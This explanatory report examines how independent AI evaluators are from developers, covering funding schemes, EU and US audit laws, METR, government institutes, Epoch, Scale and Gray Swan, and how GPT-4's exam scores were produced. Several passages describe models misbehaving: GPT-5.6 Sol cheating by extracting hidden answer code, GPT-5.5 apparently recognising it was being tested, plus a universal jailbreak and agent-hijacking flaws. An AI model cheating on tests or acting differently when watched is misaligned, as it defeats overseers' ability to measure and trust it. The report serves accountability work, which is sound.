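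Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of private companies cannot easily sell theirs, so banning everyone with shares might leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit and disclose indirect interests, such as units in an index fund. Other members of the team would only have to disclose their shares. *Key Institutional Considerations* endorses a stricter rule excluding anyone who owns such shares or has an immediate family member who does.

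The looser rule has a loophole, because a lead auditor who owns no shares could put their name to work done almost entirely by a subcontractor who owns many. Brundage and colleagues reply that people could use such a front under any conflict-of-interest rules. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for a "material" share of revenue, but they don't define "material". Other fields typically use 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients to keep each within 10%, or seven to keep each within 15%, and there may not be that many developers willing to hire it. The firm could take other work, but with a $1 million AAL-2 contract it would need at least $10 million in total fees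 to keep that client within 10%. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit. It is hard to judge whether 30% of income from one developer would be too much, since losing that client would lead to job losses but might not close the firm.

### Money from elsewhere

Having the developer pay a fee is simple because it needs no administration beyond a contract. Every alternative costs somebody else money or adds an organisation to manage it, and none fully removes the pressure on the evaluator.

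An evaluator funded by charitable grants can displease a developer without losing its funding, although it may still lose access to the next model. But it has to satisfy its donors, who may care much more about some risks than others. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the necessary scale.

Government funding brings political pressure. A minister trying to persuade an AI company to open an office may not welcome a damaging report about its model, and a new government can cut the budget. Pay caps can also make it hard to hire people whom AI companies want to hire too. Taxpayers bear the cost, and Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million.

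Insurers could also pay for evaluations. An insurer that covers a developer against claims loses money if a report is too favorable, so it has good reason to want accuracy. The developer would presumably bear much of the cost through its premiums. However, the insurer is concerned only with losses its policy covers. It might fund a test of whether a model leaks customers' data, but it has no obvious reason to check the model's bar exam score.

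Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million, which they say is comparable to the audit fees of America's largest listed companies. By the estimates above, even $10 million would pay for 16 or more AAL-1 audits. They would also limit how long evaluators who work with a single company can stay with it.

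In such a system, an evaluator that criticised one company could still get its next job from the fund. But the companies could together withhold money from a fund they considered too strict, because nothing in the proposal requires them to contribute. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put an initial $130 million for six years into a trust that it cannot revoke, but the board relies on Meta to add more money.

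### A compulsory levy and a neutral paymaster

A compulsory levy would deal with that threat, since companies could not lawfully stop paying. *Key Institutional Considerations*, published in November 2026, sets out a detailed scheme for one. It concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies of experts that would check whether an AI system meets stated requirements.

Under the scheme, the law would require companies to pay a fee in advance, scaled to how much evaluation their systems need. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. A separately governed oversight body would decide which IVOs are qualified and check the quality of their work. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help run the fund.

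When a system needed testing, qualified IVOs would bid for the job by submitting plans that stated the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. A committee of fixed-term members would discard inadequate plans before comparing prices, so an IVO could not win by offering a cheap, useless test. The company could object that the chosen IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked some qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay when the IVO reached agreed stages, such as finishing data collection or delivering the report. The IVO would earn nothing extra for praising the system or finding more faults.

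Suppose a company that sells a legal-advice tool wants to cite the tool's bar exam score. Under this scheme, the IVO would name the exam paper and grading method in its plan before testing began, and the overall result would be made public. The company could not wait for the results and then choose the paper with the best score, or hide a poor one. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original IVO could veto.

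The scheme draws on existing institutions, though they support some parts of it better than others. American listed companies pay compulsory fees to fund the PCAOB, which supervises auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, but the government does the reviewing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, or let the firm appoint one. The Health Effects Institute receives money from the US government and the motor industry, and its committees judge projects independently of both. However, it studies the health effects of air pollution and does not evaluate particular companies' cars. None of these bodies assigns compulsory product tests to competing private evaluators, so the central part of the scheme would be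 fairly new.

A neutral paymaster would still not control access to the model. The scheme therefore sends access disputes to binding arbitration and lets an IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a pass by withholding information. The scheme would have more difficulty dealing with friendships between evaluators and developers' staff, who often belong to the same small professional community, or with an evaluator's hope of working for the developer later.

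The cost is also uncertain. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives no total and acknowledges that many of the necessary bodies do not exist yet. It also notes that the leading labs release a new model about every two months on average. If bidding and testing each took a month, the developer might have replaced the model before the report came out. Assigning pre-approved IVOs in rotation, which the paper also allows, would be quicker.

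### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including for monitoring a model after it has gone on the market. This requirement applies only if a signatory can find qualified evaluators and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, only in scenarios the code specifies. Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the code as of January 2026.

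The exception means that a strict definition of independence could reduce outside testing. Suppose the EU barred evaluators that get more than 10% of their income from one developer, and only two firms met that condition. If both were busy, a signatory could truthfully report that it had found no independent evaluator and release its model without an outside test. Such a shortage is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. A looser definition would probably produce more outside tests, but each would be weaker evidence.

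In mid-2026, the Commission's AI Office was still deciding who should count as an independent evaluator, although developers had already promised to use such evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, sought experts for an online workshop on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be when a developer engages them. The office tentatively scheduled the workshop for 15 July and said the opinions it gathered would inform the development of requirements.

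Under a separate power in the AI Act, which the workshop did not cover, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Because the developer does not choose these experts, they do not need to please it to be hired again.

### What American law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws on safety and transparency but do not require an annual independent audit.

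The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though it can make auditors read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list any conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

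These rules would stop a firm that owns shares in a developer from auditing it. Their effect on a firm that earns most of its income from one developer is less clear, because the Act does not define "financial interest" and expressly permits fees. The Act also treats the auditor as an organisation, so a lead auditor who personally owns shares in the developer might only have to disclose them. On that reading, Illinois is more lenient than Brundage and colleagues would be. The audit clause also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more relaxed one the following year, as in the example of the 100 developers.

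Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The audit does not cover claims about exam results, so a developer could pass every year while publishing a misleading bar exam score.

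A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so the fine alone may not deter a company with something to hide from skipping the audit.

California took a voluntary approach in SB 813, which its governor signed on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set out how evaluators can apply to become IVOs and the criteria for judging them. An IVO must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The company can pay the IVO, but only at reasonable market rates and never according to the result. The limit to market rates is useful because an unusually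 generous flat fee could also reward leniency. IVOs will have to report each year any changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). A developer might still hire one because, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that meets the recognised standards as relevant evidence, though the audit does not settle the case.

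A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, the bill bars auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. It also bars audits by anyone with a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That is broader than a ban on financial interests and could cover, for example, an auditor whose brother runs the developer's safety team.

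The table lists the legislation that *Key Institutional Considerations* covers, as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires audits of large frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets the state designate IVOs | None |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | None |
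| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs | None |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Commissions a study of IVOs | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary IVO licence | None |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would license IVOs to assess frontier models | Audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Would license IVOs through the Commerce Department | Assessment every six months |

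President Trump has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. In an executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and he threatened to withhold some federal grants. In June 2026 the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported no sign that the White House had taken a state to court over an AI law or withheld money. Congress could override state laws more directly. The Great American AI Act would override some of them, but it would also require audits twice a year, so compulsory auditing could survive even if the Illinois law did not.

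## How independent today's evaluators are

The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so American developers still largely decide who may test an unreleased model and on what terms. Those terms vary widely, even between tests one evaluator ran in the same year.

### METR

METR's first published evaluation, in March 2023, covered GPT-4 and an early Claude model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders, and it later asked people not to describe the work as an audit. It has since obtained better terms, though all of them still restrict it in some way.

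METR is most independent in its finances. Donations provide most of its funding, and METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from people who work at frontier AI companies. As of August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so a developer it offended could not bankrupt it. But the companies it tests give it a lot of free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

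METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. This tie is much weaker than a client's fee, because METR has many other donors, but a strict list of disqualifying ties might well include it.

The contracts are a bigger problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published account. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

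The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR told readers not to treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

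OpenAI let METR publish this finding, though it must have been unwelcome. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

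Anthropic's terms were different. METR drafted a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR could therefore refuse to approve a distorted version, but readers cannot see what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

METR also had little time with Anthropic's models. It had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half of what the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations (METR, 2026). It had the same time with Claude Mythos 5.1, where it ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR did more testing on Claude Mythos 5, giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR,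 2026).

METR's most damaging criticism of Anthropic came from reviewing a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and, in summarising it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

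### What METR gave up for deeper access

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI agents internally. The companies had no right to approve the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), but each could redact its own non-public information. Each could also withdraw silently until it had approved the use of that information. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR told it in private.

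METR said, with unusual frankness, that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this influenced how hard it argued against redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An editor might cut such a claim from any report, but it is hard to be sure that METR would have cut equivalent praise of companies it hoped to work with again.

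In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that the team's six members use Anthropic's hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Because the METR team relies on Anthropic's hardware and offices, it is operationally dependent to some degree, even if Anthropic never threatens to withdraw them.

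Deep access has already let METR find something that an evaluator without it would have missed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

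Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public cannot check it. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

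Evaluators can instead work without the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which METR did in partnership with developers. The other three, done without any company involvement, all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and the developer cannot revoke access to a copy that an evaluator has already downloaded.

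### Government institutes

The UK's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute, which also helps fund METR, tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping people with cyberattacks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that bypassed the safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to automate the attack. OpenAI described the result in its 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, so the institute was evidently able to report a serious failure and have the developer disclose it publicly.

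OpenAI chose the requests, but that matters less here because the attack succeeded, which proves that a weakness exists no matter who wrote them. If the attack had failed, the safeguards might still have been vulnerable to requests that OpenAI left off its list.

The AI Security Institute often has too little time to test models thoroughly. It says it allows one to two weeks to run, check and report its lightest, automated tests, and several weeks for its most thorough ones. By that timetable, the week it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short for thorough tests. The institute also considers the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

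Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. When the Commerce Department renamed the body in June 2025, it described CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, which is a slightly awkward role for a body that also tests the industry's models. Even so, in 2025 CAISI found two serious flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI itself published an account of the flaws and said it fixed them within one business day.

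The agreements under which the two institutes test unreleased models are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could stop either institute from publishing a finding or only ask it to wait.

CAISI had no such constraint in September 2025, when it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and found that the models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. DeepSeek could not block the report. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but it was part of the Commerce Department, which had an obvious interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof of American dominance and a warning against foreign AI. The measurements may well be right, and other people can repeat many of them on the same weights, which is the best protection against bias in such a case.

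### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that tracks trends in AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch kept almost all of the problems private. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

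On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. That day Epoch published a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the web forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement when they wrote their problems.

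Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, the core of the benchmark. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of about 50 that Epoch was still preparing. It had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

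OpenAI had paid for the test used to score o3, held most of the answers and run the model itself. Readers in December 2024 would naturally have taken the score as a result on a secret test from an outside group. Even if OpenAI fully kept its promise, it could have gained an advantage by adjusting its prompts and settings to suit those problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but Epoch had no way to rule it out at the time.

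Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the start about industry funding and access to data. It also began publishing its own scores for models. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 OpenAI had just released publicly and measured about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had announced. The result was unwelcome, but it did not show that OpenAI had cheated. OpenAI may have allowed the model more computing power per question, the public version of o3 differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems.

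The holdout is a useful check, but a weak one because it is small. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them will fall between about 13% and 37% in 95% of cases. A gap between 25% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 15% on the holdout could therefore be due to chance. The holdout would expose a developer that had trained heavily on the answers and was scoring 80%, but could easily miss a gain of a few points from tuning.

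Epoch now depends much more on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in general support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $70,000 towards FrontierMath in March 2025. That income should make it easier for Epoch to refuse a contract that requires secrecy. But Coefficient Giving also has a tie to a developer, because one of its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

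### Scale AI

Scale AI has a more direct conflict of interest. It built its business on supplying developers with training data and human feedback, and it also publishes rankings of their models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive left to lead AI work at Meta. Meta is now Scale's largest shareholder, and it benefits when Scale ranks Meta's model well or Google's poorly. Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits its formal control, but it still has an interest in the results.

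Scale protects its tests mainly by keeping many of the question sets private. It has also said it will rank a model only the first time the developer encounters the questions. These measures make it harder for developers to train on the questions, but the same company still produces both training material and tests. If Scale paid 50 physicists to write practice problems for a developer and then paid them to write a private physics test, the developer's model would have practised on problems from the people who set the test, even if no question had leaked.

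Scale's work can still be good evidence. In 2024 its researchers wrote about 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public test that developers had used for years. Some models, notably from Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral, did markedly worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly learned the old ones. The strongest models showed little sign of this. In September 2025 Scale released SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test on which the best models solved about 23% of the tasks, compared with more than 70% on an older, easier test. American officials also chose Scale in February 2025 as the first private company to test models on the government's behalf.

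Scale owns its rankings, so a developer would presumably need a contract to stop Scale from publishing a score for a model already on sale. Scale has not published its contracts with the developers it ranks.

### Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan

Artificial Analysis compares models on intelligence, speed and price, mostly after their release. It can buy ordinary access, so it needs no permission to publish, and a developer that disliked its findings would struggle to shut it out. But ordinary access does not include the training data or a version of the model without refusals. A developer could also recognise the tester's account and give it faster or better service than other customers get. The founders have said that they guard against this by testing through accounts that developers cannot identify.

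The company earns money from subscriptions and from private testing for businesses, including AI companies. It says nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings. It has also accepted early access to some models, such as xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, and a firm that wants to publish on launch day has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Still, it has published results that were awkward for developers. In November 2025 it reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered more factual questions correctly than any rival it had tested, but that 88% of the model's remaining responses were wrong answers rather than refusals to answer.

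Gray Swan also tests models that anyone can buy, but it has much closer ties to developers. It sells security testing and protective software. Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of the board's safety committee. Someone with duties to both companies has a clear conflict of interest whenever Gray Swan ranks OpenAI's models against others.

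Gray Swan's public contests are more convincing than its corporate ties would suggest, because participants win prizes for breaking the models. In a 2025 contest it ran with the UK institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Gray Swan could still influence which models are tested and how attempts are scored, but it would struggle to hide a failure that thousands of outside participants were trying to find.

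### The developers' case for limited access

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, set out the developers' view in an August 2025 report. According to the Forum, outsiders can check the developer's tests, supply expertise or apply their own methods, but they fully control the design only when they apply their own methods. The Forum even allows that a developer's employees could do that work if they were sufficiently separate from the internal testing teams.

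The Forum thinks outside assessment should complement internal testing, not replace it, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". Security is a good reason for caution. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding an unreleased model would be an attractive target. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and an evaluator who suspects a problem may need a document precisely because the developer thinks it is irrelevant.

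In its playbook on test quality, OpenAI wants each report to make clear whether the evaluator was measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, since each purpose needs a different set-up. It also advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to include at least one run through Codex. Both the advice and the request are sensible when testing for dangerous abilities, because a poor test could miss them and a higher score is bad news for the developer. On a bar exam, however, a higher score is good publicity, and the same advice could make the result more flattering, so a reader would want to know who had supplied it.

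The playbook also contains an example of what cooperation can achieve. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its behaviour. It found none in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too confident that the model would behave the same way when nobody was testing it.

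OpenAI's playbook does not specify how long evaluators should have or who may block their reports, the main complaints from outsiders. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen found that SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 and METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether a model is learning to evade its developer's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems. Developers can also withdraw nearly all such access.

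More independence would not solve everything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Exam claims are much easier to check. An outsider with the exam paper, the rules and the model's answers can confirm or refute a claim such as "The model scored 298 on this paper under these rules."

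The table compares the evaluators on four conditions of independence. "Undisclosed" marks terms that neither side has made public.

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Control of the tests | Access before release | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but much free model use | Its own, plus developers' data | Often about two weeks; employee-like at Anthropic since October 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report; Anthropic can redact risk assessments but not veto them |
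| UK AI Security Institute | None | Mostly its own; OpenAI supplied requests for GPT-5.5 | About a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed |
| CAISI | None | Its own for DeepSeek; otherwise undisclosed | Yes; length undisclosed | None for DeepSeek; otherwise undisclosed |
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | OpenAI commissioned the benchmark; sum undisclosed | Epoch's, but OpenAI has most of the answers | Not needed for its own test of o3 | Contract delayed disclosure of the funding; other terms undisclosed |
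| Scale AI | Sales to developers; Meta owns 49% | Its own | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Artificial Analysis | Some private testing; share of income undisclosed | Its own | Sometimes | None for released models; otherwise undisclosed |
| Gray Swan | Sales to developers; share of income undisclosed | Its own, with partners in some contests | For some models | Undisclosed |

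## How outside contractors' exam results were produced and reported

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, its report included a table of 34 exam results. OpenAI ran most of the exams itself and hired contractors to grade essays from some of them. A group that included staff of Casetext, a legal-software company whose new product ran on GPT-4, ran the bar exam. By OpenAI's account, outsiders worked on only eight of the 34 results, but these included the bar score, which became the most famous.

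### Who did what

For most exams, OpenAI either downloaded a recent official paper or bought study material that included practice papers. Before each multiple-choice question, it showed the model worked answers from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation and picked a letter. OpenAI usually obtained two papers per exam. It adjusted its method on one and ran the model once on the other for the score. It also reported some of its own mistakes, such as a bug that cut answers short in two mathematics contests. It fixed the bug and reran both contests.

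OpenAI ran each written question only once, because human grading was too slow to allow repeated trials. One or two contractors with experience of grading such essays marked the answers that depended on good writing. These were from six AP subjects (English Language, English Literature, US History, World History, US Government and Art History) and from the GRE and SAT, which American graduate schools and colleges use for admissions. OpenAI marked its model's other written answers itself, including those in nine AP subjects such as biology and calculus, using the exam boards' published rubrics.

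OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 saved on 1 March 2023 for multiple-choice questions and an unfinished version from 23 February for written questions. GPT-4's score of 5 in AP US History combines the two, so no single version took the whole exam.

OpenAI thinks the final stage of training made little difference to GPT-4's ability. It tested the model on the exams' multiple-choice sections before and after that stage, and the average scores were 73.7% and 74.0%. But the AP Chemistry score rose from 58% to 72%, and the AP Microeconomics score fell from 90% to 77%. Some of this variation is probably chance, since those sections had only 60 and 30 questions, but the choice of version could still change the grade on an individual exam.

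A separate team ran the bar exam. Katz and Bommarito, who had tested GPT-3.5, worked with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team took the essays and practical tasks from the July 2022 exam and the multiple-choice questions from an official practice paper. They gave GPT-4 each written question one sub-question at a time, and two of the four agreed on the marks. OpenAI supplied the unreleased model and searched its own training data for the questions.

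| Step | AP and GRE essays | Other written answers | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | OpenAI | OpenAI | Katz and colleagues |
| Supplying the model | OpenAI (23 February version) | OpenAI (mostly the 23 February version) | OpenAI (an early version, date not given) |
| Running the test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Katz and colleagues |
| Grading | One or two contractors | OpenAI | Two of the authors; software for multiple choice |
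| Publishing the score | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the authors in their own paper |

### The hired graders

The contractors were external and probably competent, but they controlled only one of the five steps. OpenAI chose the questions and the model version, and decided how to prompt the model. It showed the model a high-scoring GRE essay first so that the answers would not be unnaturally short.

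A grader who receives essays from the developer cannot tell how the developer selected them, for example whether it generated ten essays on each question and sent only the best. OpenAI says it ran each question once, and nothing suggests otherwise, but the contractors could not have confirmed it.

The marks offer some reassurance about the grading, because the contractors were evidently able to give low ones. GPT-4 got 2 out of 5 in both AP English subjects and 4 out of 6 in GRE writing, no better than GPT-3.5 in any of the three. OpenAI published these results even though they were unflattering for a new flagship model.

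OpenAI still decided what to release. The contractors also graded SAT essays, but the results table has no SAT essay score. This may be because the College Board stopped offering the essay to most students in 2021.

"One or two" graders is also too vague, because nobody can measure agreement on an essay that only one person marked. A detailed table gives GPT-4 52.78% of the marks on the three AP English Language essays, which is 9.5 out of 18. AP graders award whole marks, so two people probably disagreed about at least one essay and OpenAI averaged their marks, but readers should not have to infer this from the score.

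### Casetext and CodeX

Casetext launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, on 1 March 2023. Its tasks included reviewing documents, drafting research memos and preparing for depositions. The legal journalist Ambrogi reported that Casetext, when it announced the bar result, confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. Arredondo, the company's co-founder, said the model heralded "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law".

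Casetext was a customer of OpenAI and used the result to promote its own product. It therefore had a direct commercial interest in a high score and was not a third party in the usual sense.

OpenAI credited the test to "Casetext and Stanford CodeX". The two names referred to one team of four people, two of whom worked for Casetext, although the wording suggests a company and a university checking each other. CodeX is Stanford's centre for legal informatics. Arredondo was both a fellow there and a Casetext executive, and Katz and Bommarito were also affiliated with CodeX.

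Katz and Bommarito had less obvious interests. They had already published a failing score for GPT-3.5, which is good evidence that they would report bad news. But they had not needed anyone's permission to do that, as they would for GPT-4, which was still unreleased. They had also predicted that a model might pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months, so a pass would support their prediction.

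In *Just the Beginning*, an article from Katz's law school, Molander reports that someone approached Katz about testing GPT-4 before its release, and that the paper came out as part of the launch event. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, wrote that OpenAI had let experts try the model to show how powerful it was. Bucerius Law School, where Katz also held a position, presented the paper as a collaboration with OpenAI.

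The team has not published its terms with OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have announced a failing result on launch day. But the team could have repeated the test later through ordinary paid access, so OpenAI had less to gain by suppressing a bad result.

The best defence of the bar test is its documentation. Katz and colleagues posted the model's written answers, their marks for each sub-question, and links to good answers by real candidates. They could not post the multiple-choice questions, but anyone can buy them. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) criticises OpenAI's percentile and the essay grading but calls the paper "very well-documented and transparent" about how it computed its scores. Martínez, who declared no conflict of interest, reran the multiple-choice part, and the model got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% in the original.

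That replication should remove most worries about Casetext's influence on the results for half of the exam. The written half is harder to check because its grades depend on the authors' own judgement. They describe the graders as a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, but don't say whether either worked for Casetext. A sceptical reader can regrade the posted answers, though only a lawyer is likely to do it well.

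GPT-4 would have passed even if its written answers had been marked somewhat more strictly. It earned 157 points on multiple choice and 140 on the written parts, for a total of 297 (OpenAI reported 298). The pass mark was 270, so it needed 113 written points, an average of about 3.4 out of 6 instead of the 4.2 it received. A few points either way mattered much more for its rank among human candidates.

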